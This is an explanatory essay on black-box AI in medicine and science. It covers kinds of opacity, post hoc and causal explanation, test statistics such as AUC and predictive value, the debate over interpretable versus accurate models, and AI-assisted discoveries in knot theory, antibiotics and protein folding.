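# Black-box AI in science and medicine: when a result can be used without an explanation, and who must answer for it

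## What makes an AI system a black box, and what counts as an explanation?

A black-box AI system is one whose inputs and outputs people can observe, but whose steps from input to output they cannot follow. Scientists and doctors now use many such systems, for example to predict the shape of a protein or to estimate a patient's risk of disease from a scan. Most are built with machine learning, in which engineers have a program adjust a large set of numbers until its outputs match known examples, instead of writing the rules themselves. The resulting system can be accurate even if its makers cannot explain any single output. Anyone who wants to act on that output must then ask whether they may use it and who has to answer for it if it is wrong.

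Two medical tools, one simple and one opaque, illustrate the difficulty. The simple one is CURB-65, a score for patients who arrive at hospital with pneumonia. The doctor adds one point for each of the following, using the cut-offs listed in *Association between the imbalance in peripheral lymphocyte subsets and pneumonia-associated acute respiratory distress syndrome in adults*: new confusion, blood urea above 7 mmol/L, a breathing rate of 30 or more a minute, low blood pressure (systolic below 90 or diastolic 60 or below) and an age of 65 or over. In *Defining community acquired pneumonia severity on presentation to hospital* (2003), which introduced the score, the risk of death was 0.7% for patients with no points, 17% with three, 41.5% with four and 57% with five.

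A 72-year-old woman with normal urea is confused, breathes 32 times a minute and has a systolic pressure of 84. She scores four points, which corresponds to a risk of 41.5%. Her doctor can name the four findings behind that figure and work out that with normal blood pressure she would have scored three points, with a risk of 17%. The doctor can also see that the score gives no point for some findings, such as low blood oxygen, and so knows that the score has not already counted that measurement.

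The other tool is a neural network, a program made of layers of simple units, each of which weights the numbers it receives, adds them up and passes on the result. In *Deep learning predicts cardiovascular disease risks from lung cancer screening*, Chao, Shan and colleagues (2021) trained one on 30,286 low-dose chest scans to estimate the risk of heart and blood vessel disease. A doctor who gets a high estimate from it can say which scan it came from and how well such estimates performed in tests, but not which features of the scan raised it or how far it would fall if the arteries held less calcium. If she knows that the patient's father died young of a heart attack, she cannot tell how much of that inherited risk the estimate already reflects.

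### Kinds of opacity

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) calls a model a black box if its function is too complicated for any human to comprehend, or if somebody owns it and keeps it secret. The scan-reading network is a black box in the first sense. Even if its makers published every weight, a reader would understand little more about how it works.

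A model that is kept secret can be simple. In 2018 Epic Systems, a company that supplies software to hospitals, released a model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) describes this first version as a penalized logistic regression, an equation that multiplies each measurement by a fixed weight, adds up the products and turns the sum into a probability. Someone who had the weights could check the calculation by hand, but Epic kept the model proprietary. The second version, from 2022, is also proprietary, and it is hard to follow because it adds together the outputs of many decision trees.

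The cause of the opacity matters because it determines the remedy and, to some extent, who is to blame. A company can end secrecy by publishing how its system works, but publishing doesn't remove opacity caused by complexity. A third cause, which Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, take from the sociologist Jenna Burrell, is the user's lack of technical training, which teaching can remedy. In *Deep opacity in AI*, the philosopher Vincent Müller (2025) classifies opacity by who is unable to learn the reasons for a result. He calls it "shallow" when the person affected cannot learn them but the institution could, "standard" when the experts cannot either, and "deep" when no expert could remove the opacity even in principle. His example of deep opacity is a set of personal data. No one can know today what some future method will extract from it, so no one can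 promise patients that anonymous records will stay anonymous.

Complexity can leave people ignorant in two ways. Doboszewski and Elder report that philosophers of deep learning distinguish between not knowing how a network learns and not knowing what it has learned. Engineers could log every change that training made to the weights of the scan-reading network and still not know whether the finished network relies on calcium in the arteries, the size of the heart or an accidental feature such as the make of the scanner. A researcher who blanks out the heart in a set of test scans and finds that accuracy collapses has learned something about what the network uses, but nothing about how training produced that reliance. Users usually have a more pressing need to know what the network has learned, because it may fail in the next hospital if it relies on the make of the scanner, and could lead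 to a discovery if it relies on a real sign of disease that nobody had noticed.

The standard philosophical definition of opacity predates current AI systems and comes from work on computer simulation. Paul Humphreys noticed that no person or group could check all the steps between a simulation's starting model and its output. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2008) therefore defines a process as epistemically opaque to an agent X at a time t if and only if X does not know, at t, all of its "epistemically relevant elements". The process is *essentially* opaque to X if X's nature makes that knowledge impossible.

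On this definition, opacity is a relation between a process and a person, so the same sepsis model can be transparent to an engineer at Epic and opaque to the doctor on the ward. Opacity also depends on what counts as "relevant", which Humphreys leaves open. He remarks that mathematicians may disagree about whether a step is part of what justifies a theorem or too trivial to include, and that philosophers have long argued over whether the user of a scientific instrument must know how it works inside. Someone who defends opaque models can therefore admit that nobody understands the weights but deny that anybody needs to, provided that the tests are good.

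Later definitions focus more on the person who must decide. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek, whom Müller follows here, call a process opaque to people who cannot reach and survey every step of its *justification*, rather than every element of the process itself. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity reverse engineering and social externalities of LLMs*, also asks whether the decision-maker or responsible agent can follow the steps in a timely manner. By that standard, a model that a specialist could work out in six months is still opaque to an intensive-care doctor who has ten minutes.

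### What people mean by an explanation

People who ask for an explanation of an AI result may want any of four things, and a tool can supply one without the others.

They may want an interpretable model. Rudin declines to give a single definition, because what counts as interpretable varies from field to field, but the usual mark is a limit on the model's form. The designers may allow only a handful of variables, since people can hold about seven things in mind at once, or they may require that the predicted risk never falls as some measurement rises. Between full transparency and a light constraint of this sort there are many degrees. CURB-65 stands near the transparent end, and its explanation is exact because the explanation and the model are the same thing. (Rudin also holds that such models seldom cost accuracy, which others dispute.)

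A post hoc explanation is an account of an opaque model's output that a second method produces afterwards. It might be a simpler model that approximates the opaque one, or a heat map of the parts of a scan that most influenced the output. The explanation can never match the model completely. If it did, Rudin points out, it would equal the original model and nobody would need the original. So its faithfulness, the degree to which it reflects what the model relied on, is always in question.

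An explanation can match a model's outputs closely without describing how the model computes them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simpler model to the scores, with race as one of its terms, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a model that includes race can reproduce the scores of one that never used it. Heat maps show which regions of an image influenced a network's output, but not what the network did with them. Rudin prints two nearly identical heat maps for one photograph, one as evidence that it shows a Siberian husky and the other as evidence that it shows a transverse flute. Experiments are needed to determine whether explanations like these help clinicians.

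Scientists often want a causal explanation of the disease or phenomenon itself, which interpretable models do not automatically provide. Rudin distinguishes between how a model works and how the world works. CURB-65 is fully transparent, but it does not explain why pneumonia kills, and it gives a doctor no reason to expect that lowering a patient's urea would lower the risk of death as well as the score. According to Wong and colleagues, the first Epic sepsis model used antibiotics as a predictor. Antibiotic orders may well be associated with sepsis, since doctors give antibiotics when they already suspect infection, but they do not cause it.

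Whether opacity rules out causal understanding is less clear. Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that "link uncertainty", a lack of scientific evidence connecting a model to the phenomenon, limits how much people can understand with the model's help, rather than its complexity or black-box nature. An opaque network that picks up a sign of disease which physiologists have studied for decades may add more to their understanding than a readable formula built on an unexplained correlation.

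The remaining kind of explanation is a justification for acting, and Müller thinks the whole worry about black boxes starts here. A patient who asks why a donor organ will go to someone else wants the reasons that entitled the hospital to decide as it did, not an account of which weights multiplied which inputs. Müller therefore asks that the people who use the machine, rather than the machine itself, be able to explain the decisions they based on it. He grants that this demand rises with the stakes and that people are not especially good at meeting it.

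Supporters of computational reliabilism believe that a record of success can serve as such a reason. As Doboszewski and Elder summarize the view, researchers may believe a system's results if the process behind them yields trustworthy results most of the time, whether or not anyone can follow it. A critic will reply that a tool with a good average may still be wrong about *this* patient, or may have reached its figure by a criterion that no hospital would defend in public. Knowing how a model works can also count against using it. If a faithful explanation showed that the scan-reading network responded to the make of the scanner, the doctor would understand the output better but have less reason to act on it.

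Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, complicate these distinctions because they can write out their reasons in fluent prose. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) calls this "self-explanation", meaning an account that the model produces to justify its own output. The paper's glossary groups "chain-of-thought", the intermediate steps that a model writes on the way to an answer, with superficial and pseudo-scientific accounts, and separates it from scientific explanation. That grouping is harsh, and chain-of-thought differs from an ordinary post hoc explanation because steps written before the answer can influence it. But the text is still an output of the network, not a record of the arithmetic that produced each word, so its faithfulness needs separate evidence, as it does for post hoc explanations.

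The same text can also help justify a decision. Suppose a model recommends stopping a drug and cites a potassium level and a known interaction. A doctor can look up both. If they are correct, they are good reasons to stop the drug, even if the model's answer depended on something else. The doctor then has a justification she has checked herself, but she knows no more than before about how the model produced its answer.

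### Measuring whether a tool is right

If tests of an AI system are to stand in for an explanation, their results need careful reading. *Sensitivity* is the share of ill people whom the system flags, and *specificity* is the share of healthy people whom it clears. When the system flags a patient, the doctor most wants to know the chance that it is right. This is the *positive predictive value*, which can't be worked out from sensitivity and specificity alone because it also depends on how common the disease is.

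Suppose that 10,000 people take a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and that 1% of them are ill.

| | Ill | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 990 | 1,080 |
| No alarm | 10 | 8,910 | 8,920 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The test correctly flags 90 of the 100 ill people, but it also flags 990 of the 9,900 healthy ones. Only 90 of its 1,080 alarms are right, so its positive predictive value is 8.3%. If 10% of the people were ill, the same test would give 900 true alarms and 900 false ones, and its positive predictive value would be 50%. The overall percentage of correct answers is no more reliable. This test is right about 90% of the 10,000 people, while a tool that called everybody healthy would be right about 99% but miss every ill person.

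Most tools produce a score, and the hospital chooses the threshold above which the score triggers an alarm. A lower threshold detects more ill people but also causes more false alarms. The *area under the curve*, or AUC (AUROC in some papers), summarizes performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen ill person has a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The network of Chao and colleagues reached 0.871 on a separate test set of 2,085 people. Because AUC depends only on the order of the scores, doubling every patient's estimated risk would leave it unchanged, even though the new estimates would mislead patients about their risk.

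A high AUC also doesn't guarantee that alarms are worth heeding, so the review *Transforming sepsis management* calls for sensitivity and positive predictive value at the threshold clinicians will use. Wong and colleagues reported both when they tested the second Epic sepsis model at four US health systems. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, the AUC was 0.92, but with the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 20% of alarms were right, despite a specificity of 96%. At Oregon Health & Science University, the AUC (0.85) and specificity (88%) were lower, but 26% of alarms were right because sepsis was more than three times as common among the patients there. Although each site had first tuned the model on its own past patients, the threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from a score of 14 at the University of Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a patient with a score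 of 20 would have set off an alarm at Michigan but not at Emory.

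## Does an explainable model have to be less accurate?

Many researchers assume that an interpretable model must give up some accuracy. Bodies and diseases are complicated, so a model simple enough for a person to follow will probably leave out something that a complex one could use. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman called this conflict the "Occam dilemma". *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), a tutorial for clinical researchers, takes a milder view. It recommends interpretable models for high-stakes decisions but cautions that the classical ones often handle the nonlinear patterns in health data poorly. If the assumption is right, a hospital that insists on a model its doctors can follow must accept some extra wrong predictions.

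### The argument from many good models

Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and explainability a myth, at least as a general rule. A 2016 graph from DARPA, the US defence research agency, shows accuracy falling as explainability rises, but she points out that the graph had no units on its axes and wasn't based on data. Her own claim concerns structured data, meaning tables with meaningful columns such as age, blood pressure or number of past admissions. She argues that if the columns are well prepared, neural networks and other complex methods often do no better on such data than logistic regression or a short list of rules.

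One of her examples is a table of credit histories that FICO, a US credit-scoring company, released for a competition in 2018. The organisers did not expect an interpretable model to do as well as a black box, so they told entrants to build a black box and then explain it. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports how seven methods did on this table. An eight-layer neural network had an AUC of 0.792, logistic regression 0.801 and an interpretable additive model 0.806. A random forest, an opaque method that combines many decision trees, had the lowest score, 0.757. The other six methods differed by less than the scores varied from one test sample to the next. The methods also relied on different columns, so they had not all converged on the same answer.

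Many different models can be about equally accurate on the same data. Breiman called this the "Rashomon effect", after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same killing. The *Rashomon set* is all the models whose accuracy is close to the best. Rudin argues that if this set is large and varied, it probably contains at least one model that people can understand, since simple functions can often approximate complicated ones.

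Noise helps explain why the Rashomon set is so often large. In a noisy problem, the recorded variables do not fully determine the outcome, so two patients with the same age, blood pressure and test results may fare differently. A very flexible model partly memorizes random variation in its training data and then does worse on new patients. An analyst who notices this switches to a simpler family of models, in which a larger share perform about equally well. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) shows that noisier data lead in this way to larger Rashomon sets, relative to the number of models under consideration.

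By this argument, a good interpretable model probably exists, but somebody still has to find it. Rudin admits that finding one can take heavy computation and expert knowledge, and one of her medical collaborators spent months trying to build a scoring system by hand. She also counts more models as simple than Breiman probably did. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) suggests that Breiman saw a trade-off because he was thinking of linear models and of CART, a 1984 method that builds decision trees without searching for the best one. A hospital that compares a neural network only with a basic logistic regression may therefore find an accuracy gap that a better interpretable model would close.

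Readable models can also help people correct the data. When Rudin's team predicted failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms performed within 1% of each other on a fixed dataset. But the power engineers could read the simpler models and pointed out errors in the records, and correcting those errors improved the predictions significantly.

### Images, sound and text

Much of this argument depends on the data having meaningful columns. In a photograph, the columns are pixels, and a reader learns nothing from a rule about the brightness of one pixel, however short the rule is. The same is true of a rule about a single instant of a sound recording. Neural networks build their own features from such raw data, which makes them accurate but also hard to follow.

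Many of these problems also have little noise. A photograph that contains a chair always contains a chair, as Rudin puts it, so there is a right answer, and complex models can keep getting closer to it. She accepts that very complex networks now dominate vision and language, and that the Rashomon effect may be weaker there.

Medical scans share features of both classes. Whether an X-ray shows a broken bone is much like the question about the chair, but whether a patient will develop heart disease depends on much that no scan records. The chest-scan network of Chao and colleagues had to predict an uncertain outcome from raw pixels. That uncertainty suggests that a simple model might match the network's accuracy, but only if someone first turned the scans into meaningful measurements, such as the amount of calcium in the arteries, and those measurements kept the information needed for the prediction.

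For images, Rudin proposes building part of the explanation into the network. Her group's prototype networks compare parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures and add up the similarities. One labels a bird a clay-colored sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of clay-colored sparrows in the training pictures. She reports that these networks are about as accurate as the networks they are based on, though harder to train. They are less transparent than CURB-65. The user can see which parts the network matched but may not be able to tell why it treats them as alike, because it learned its measure of similarity from data.

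### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a US project from the mid-1990s that compared methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate method. Their AUC was 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression, and about 0.02 higher than logistic regression on another. The researchers nevertheless decided against using neural networks on patients and chose logistic regression.

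The warning came from a third method, a program that produced readable if-then rules and was less accurate than the networks. According to one of its rules, pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were *less* likely to die than other patients. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment there worked so well that their death rate fell below average. If a hospital had used a model that had learned this pattern to decide whom to admit, it might have sent asthmatic patients home without the care that had been keeping such patients alive.

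Nobody had seen this pattern in the neural networks, but the researchers inferred that the networks must have learned it too, since they had trained on the same data. The researchers knew several ways to correct for asthma, such as removing that column and retraining, but they worried about similar patterns that had not shown up in any rule. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have received more aggressive treatment. Logistic regression had also learned that asthma was protective, but anyone could see the weight in that model and change it.

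Caruana and colleagues later returned to the second dataset, which covered 14,199 patients, 10.86% of whom had died. They used a *generalized additive model* (GAM), which calculates a risk score by adding one term for each variable:

score = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(temperature) + f₃(asthma) + …

Each f is a curve fitted to the data, which a doctor can inspect. The curve for age is flat up to 50 and climbs steeply from 66 to 90, which a straight line could not match. The model then converts the score into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−score)). A temperature above 41.5°C adds at least one point to the score, which would be enough to raise a patient's risk from 10% to about 23%. The team's extended version, GA²M, also includes terms for selected pairs of variables, in this case ten pairs. The table gives each method's AUC on this task and on predicting which patients would return to hospital within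 30 days.

| Model | Type | Pneumonia death | Readmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Interpretable | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| GAM | Interpretable | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| GA²M | Interpretable | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest | Opaque | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost | Opaque | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

GA²M, the best interpretable model, came first on pneumonia and practically tied on readmission with LogitBoost, which adds up many small models. The comparison includes no neural network, but the 1990s networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same pneumonia data, which would put them near 0.86, level with GA²M. The readmission result is a weaker case for interpretability because that model has more than 4,000 terms, too many for anyone to keep in mind. The team instead lists the terms that contribute most to an individual patient's risk.

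The pneumonia model again showed asthma as protective, along with chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that earlier and more aggressive care explains the last two as well. A user can delete such a term or redraw its curve. The talk abstract *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* adds that the 1990s neural network had probably learned the chest-pain pattern too, but nobody knew because the rule program had produced no rule about it.

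Ordinary testing would not have caught the mistake. The test patients came from the same records as the training patients, so test patients with asthma also died at a lower rate, and a model that treated asthma as dangerous would have scored no better and perhaps worse. Whether the pattern is an error depends on how the model is used. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) considers the unrepaired model good for health insurers, who need to predict deaths under existing care, but says it needs repair before it guides treatment.

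The case is a weaker argument against ever using an opaque model. The rule program revealed the asthma pattern even though the neural networks couldn't be read, so a hospital could train a readable model to audit its data and still use an opaque one on patients. But the hospital would have to trust that the readable model had revealed every dangerous pattern, and in the 1990s the rules missed at least two likely ones. Correcting a readable model also takes judgement, because the records contain few asthmatic patients who went without intensive care and so can't be used to determine how much risk the corrected term should add.

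### The gap in recent clinical studies

Recent comparisons on patient records mostly find small gaps between opaque and interpretable models, and the opaque model is not always ahead. Several test XGBoost, a widely used opaque method that adds up decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. In *Prediction of in-hospital death among patients admitted to a tertiary care hospital*, XGBoost had an AUC of 0.916 and logistic regression 0.904, a statistically significant difference, while a random forest scored slightly below logistic regression. For emergency patients, *Development and internal validation of triage-stage prediction models for short-term critical outcomes* gives XGBoost a lead of 0.015, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.010 to 0.040, so the true difference could be zero. *Investigating Protective and Risk Factors and Predictive Insights*, a study of perinatal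 mental health among Aboriginal people, reports a higher score for an interpretable model, with 0.821 for an explainable boosting machine (a modern additive model) and 0.795 for the best opaque model.

Stricter limits on a model can reduce its accuracy more. *An interpretable data-driven approach to optimizing clinical fall risk assessment* (2025) compares XGBoost with a points score that fits into a hospital's existing routine. XGBoost performed better, but the points score still improved substantially on the tool already in use.

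In a larger study, *Translation of Black-Box Clinical Prediction Models into Standalone Transparent Nomograms*, Pigot, Lisboa and colleagues (2026) tried to turn opaque models into readable ones, using records of 50,356 heart transplants to predict death within a year. They trained neural networks, random forests and XGBoost on transplants from 2000 to 2016 and extracted the effects of single variables and pairs of variables from each model. They selected and weighted these effects by fitting them to the actual deaths. The result was a *nomogram*, a chart on which a doctor adds up points. They tested it on transplants from 2020 to 2022, after a change in allocation policy had brought in sicker patients.

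All the nomograms met the team's preset target of keeping at least 90% of the original model's advantage over chance. The target allowed a modest loss. If the original had an AUC of 0.70, which is 0.20 above chance, a nomogram would need an AUC above 0.68. Pigot and colleagues also compared the nomograms from the opaque models with three kinds of additive model that they had trained from scratch. The nomograms did better than one kind, which uses small neural networks to draw its curves, and showed no detectable difference from the other two, though the comparison could not establish equivalence.

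Accuracy can change more when a model is tested on new patients than when it is swapped for another model. In *Real-world risk stratification for coronary heart disease*, the most accurate system combined several models and had an AUC of 0.952 on past records but 0.888 on patients followed forward in time. That drop was nearly four times the system's lead over XGBoost, which scored 0.871 on the later patients. The researchers described LASSO, a form of regression that drops unhelpful variables, as comparable to XGBoost, but they chose XGBoost, partly because a post hoc method could explain its individual predictions.

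A lower score can be a better measure of how a model would perform in real use. *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction* (2026) examines models that read clinical notes to predict when patients will leave hospital. The notes sometimes contain phrases about the discharge that would not be available when a real prediction is made. When the researchers used explanations to find and suppress these cues, AUC fell modestly in several settings, but the predicted probabilities became more accurate and less overconfident.

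These studies support Rudin on structured data, where the gaps are often too small to distinguish from chance. They provide little evidence about scans, and a reader cannot tell from a 0.01 gap in AUC how many patients a tool would miss.

### The charge of "lethal prejudice"

Suppose a programme screens 100,000 people, 600 of whom have cancer. An opaque tool with a sensitivity of 90% finds 540 of the cancers, and an interpretable tool with a sensitivity of 87% finds 522. If both raise the same number of false alarms, choosing the interpretable tool means missing 18 more cancers.

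Because of losses like these, the philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that a blanket preference for simpler models is "simply a lethal prejudice" unless there is concrete assurance that other benefits to patients make up for the added risk. This was part of his wider defence of accurate but opaque tools. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) quotes London and mentions a study that seems to support him, in which participants in citizens' juries were less inclined to put interpretability above accuracy in healthcare than in other settings.

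The three philosophers reply that patients benefit from what clinicians do with an output, so the more accurate model can lead to worse care. Doctors may ignore a tool they cannot understand. Research on "algorithm aversion" has found that people often reject an algorithm's advice even when following it would give better results, and that they do so more when they are experts, have seen the algorithm make a mistake or find it opaque. Some clinicians want a tool only to point out suspicious areas that they will examine anyway, and they may care more about understanding why it chose an area than about its overall accuracy. Hatherley and colleagues add that even if the preference for readable models is a prejudice, designers have reason to respect it, because patients don't benefit from a tool that clinicians won't use.

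In the screening example, the opaque tool's lead is 18 cancers out of 540. Doctors would still find more cancers with the interpretable tool if they acted on all of its correct alarms but dismissed more than one in thirty of the opaque tool's correct alarms.

This shows only that the reversal is possible. Hatherley and colleagues rely on studies of how people treat algorithms, not on a trial in which patients did better with the less accurate tool. Doctors might learn to trust an opaque tool as its record grew, or trust a readable one too much, and only experiments with clinicians can show how often either occurs. The two sides are closer than the word "lethal" suggests. London objects to a blanket preference for simplicity. His critics accept that opaque systems could bring substantial benefits, but object to a blanket preference for accuracy. They disagree mainly over what to assume when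 nobody has measured the effect on patients.

Rudin would put the burden of proof on whoever sells the black-box model. She suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. That rule would be hard to enforce because it is difficult in practice to prove whether an accurate interpretable model exists for a given dataset, as *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) acknowledges. Her weaker proposal would only require sellers to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task, a comparison they can carry out.

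A fair comparison would settle whether explainable models are less accurate than black-box ones. It would put the same effort into both kinds of model and test them on patients from other hospitals. Equal effort matters because many published clinical models had never been compared with a well-tuned classical model, according to a review cited in *Scalable Clinical Data Infrastructure and Comparative ML Evaluation for Hospitalisation Risk Prediction* (2026). The same paper warns against choosing models mainly by AUC and cites advice to check the predicted risks themselves.

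Where a gap in accuracy remains, only a study of clinicians using each tool can settle the dispute between London and his critics. A randomized trial would assign some clinics the opaque tool and others the interpretable one, then count the cancers that doctors found and the patients who survived. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between finding 90% and 87% of cancers, the trial would need roughly 1,800 people with cancer in each group. If 600 of every 100,000 people screened had cancer, each group would need about 300,000 people, and more if whole clinics rather than individuals were randomized. A cheaper study would have the same doctors read the same scans with each tool, but it would measure their decisions, not what happened to the patients.

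## When can scientists use an AI result that nobody can explain?

Scientists can often check a model's answer without using the model. A chemist can test a molecule on a dish of bacteria, and a mathematician can go through a proof line by line. If the check is good enough, it may not matter that nobody knows how the model arrived at the answer. Such checks exist for almost every result in some fields and for hardly any in others.

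### Proposing a claim and justifying it

In the nineteenth century the chemist August Kekulé said that a dream about a snake biting its tail had given him the idea that benzene molecules are rings. Chemists accept the ring because of experiments, and the dream is not evidence for or against it. Philosophers of science call the process of coming up with an idea the *context of discovery*, and the methods used to test and support it the *context of justification*. They usually credit the distinction to Hans Reichenbach, who drew it in 1938, and to Karl Popper.

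In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, Duede (2022) argues that philosophers who worry about opaque networks have paid too little attention to discovery. Scientists who use a network only to decide which idea to pursue don't have to defend the network, because they will defend the idea by other means.

His main example comes from the mathematics of knots. Some numbers describe the geometry of the space around a knot, while another, the *signature*, comes from algebra. Mathematicians suspected that the two were connected but could not say how. They trained a network to predict a knot's signature from the geometric numbers, and it was right about 78% of the time, where chance would have given 25%. Some relationship therefore probably existed. They next measured how strongly the network's error depended on each input, and three inputs stood out. From these the mathematicians defined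 a new quantity, the "natural slope", and guessed a formula that tied it to the signature. They then constructed knots that broke the formula, and refined it into a theorem:

|2σ − slope| ≤ c · vol · inj⁻³

Here σ is the signature, c is a fixed constant, vol is the volume of the space around the knot, and inj roughly measures how wide that space is at its narrowest point. The proof doesn't use the neural network, so someone who distrusts neural networks can still accept the theorem.

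Duede seems right that the team could have found the same three inputs by trying out combinations, only more slowly. This is Duede's reply to the objection that picking out the inputs was a post hoc explanation, which would mean the network was not fully opaque. The proof would also stand even if the measurement had given a poor account of the network.

His other example is weaker. A network forecast the locations of earthquake aftershocks with an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.583 for the best existing theory, and its forecasts led geophysicists to three measures of stress that the theory had left out. But in 2019 Arnaud Mignan and Marco Broccardo matched the network's score with a logistic regression that had two adjustable parameters. A model that the geophysicists could interpret might have led them to the same measures.

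Duede thinks opacity does matter when scientists treat the output itself as the finding, as in protein folding. He thinks good results on test data are enough to guide a search but usually not enough to justify a claim. In *AI4Science and the Context Distinction*, Mizrahi is stricter and would not let scientists use black boxes to justify claims at all until somebody can explain them. He argues that other researchers must be able to inspect a scientific method, and nobody can inspect how a black box analyses its data. He adds that an idea's origin rarely guarantees its truth, so "the computer said so" should not count as a justification.

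The point about origins does not fully support Mizrahi's conclusion. Kekulé's dream is not evidence because dreams have no record of being right about chemistry, but a model may have such a record. Supporters of computational reliabilism would count that record as a reason to believe the model's next output. Doboszewski and Elder point out that philosophers of experiment have long accepted that people can trust an instrument, such as a microscope, without understanding how it works. The disagreement is then about how good the model's record is and whether it covers the case in question.

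### Antibiotics and the laboratory test

The search for new antibiotics fits Duede's account well, because a laboratory can test a model's suggestions directly. In *A deep learning approach to antibiotic discovery*, Stokes, Yang and colleagues (2020) first tested 2,335 molecules on the gut bacterium *E. coli* and found 120 that cut its growth by at least 80%. They trained a neural network on the results. The network treats a molecule as a set of atoms joined by bonds, and passes information along the bonds to build a description of each bond's surroundings. It combines these descriptions into a list of numbers, which it uses to estimate the probability that the molecule will stop the bacteria growing.

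The team then used the network to rank molecules it had not been trained on, and tested some of them. The molecules came from a library of 6,111 compounds that other researchers had already studied as treatments for human diseases, a tuberculosis library with very different chemistry, and a selection of 107 million molecules from an online database. The team retrained the network as new results came in.

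| Molecules tested | Number | Active |
|---|---|---|
| Drug library, highest-ranked | 99 | 51 |
| Drug library, lowest-ranked | 63 | 2 |
| Tuberculosis library, 200 highest and 100 lowest | 300 | 0 |
| Online database, high-scoring and unlike known antibiotics | 23 | 8 |

The highest-ranked molecules in the drug library were active about ten times as often as the training molecules. The tuberculosis library produced no active molecules, but the network's low scores there had been a warning sign. The highest was about 0.37, compared with 0.97 in the drug library. The eight successes from the online database met an easier standard than the others, because the team counted activity against any of five species of bacteria.

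The team picked one of the 51 active molecules in the drug library of 6,111 because it was still in early development, looked unlike the training molecules and had low predicted toxicity. It had been studied as a diabetes treatment, and they renamed it halicin. (The review *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of Antibiotics* wrongly describes halicin as a find from more than 100 million molecules.) The team infected wounds on mice with a strain of *Acinetobacter baumannii* that resists the usual antibiotics. Untreated wounds reached about 100 million bacteria per gram. In five of the six mice treated with halicin, the count fell below 1,000, the lowest the test could detect.

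The network had no information about how any molecule kills bacteria. The team's later laboratory experiments suggested that halicin disrupts the difference in acidity across the bacterial membrane. They therefore have a good idea of why halicin works, but almost no idea why the network ranked it 89th. They don't need to explain the ranking, because the evidence that halicin works comes from tests in dishes and mice.

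Opacity is still a drawback at this stage. Stokes and colleagues tried five other models on the same library, and four of them ranked halicin between 273rd and 1,987th. A team that used one of those four and tested only the top 99 molecules would have missed it. Nobody tested the thousands of molecules in the middle of the ranking. If the network wrongly gave low scores to a whole family of useful molecules, a readable model might make that error visible, but the laboratory results would not.

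A later search tried to find chemical reasons for the network's predictions. In a study published in 2023, Felix Wong and colleagues (not the Wong of the sepsis study) trained networks on tests of 39,312 compounds against *Staphylococcus aureus* and on tests of toxicity to human cells, then used them to score about 12 million molecules. For the promising ones, an algorithm removed parts of each molecule to find a small fragment that the network still rated as highly active. Chemists could then search for a whole class of molecules built around that fragment instead of following up one candidate at a time.

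The fragment is a post hoc explanation, so it needed testing as much as the prediction did. The team tested 283 compounds, and the active ones tended to belong to the classes identified from the fragments. In mice, one class reduced infections with MRSA, a drug-resistant form of the bacterium. Wong says in the Broad Institute's *With AI, researchers identify a new class of antibiotic candidates* that these molecules attack bacterial membranes without substantially damaging human ones. Here the explanation helped the chemists decide what to test next rather than justify the result.

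In 2025 Aarti Krishnan and colleagues used AI models to design molecules from scratch. They made 24, and seven were active against bacteria. That same year, Denise Catacutan and colleagues found an antibiotic called enterololin by ordinary screening and used an AI model to predict which bacterial proteins it blocks. Laboratory experiments then supported the prediction. In each of these projects, laboratory experiments could determine whether a molecule kills bacteria or treats a mouse, but only clinical trials can test whether it is safe and effective in people.

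### AlphaFold's confidence scores

AlphaFold, a neural network from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. According to the 2024 Nobel Prize announcement, which Mizrahi quotes, it can predict the structure of virtually all the 200 million proteins that researchers have identified, and more than two million people have used it. Laboratories can measure a protein's structure but could never measure that many, so most users have a prediction that no experiment has checked, and they rely on the confidence score AlphaFold gives it.

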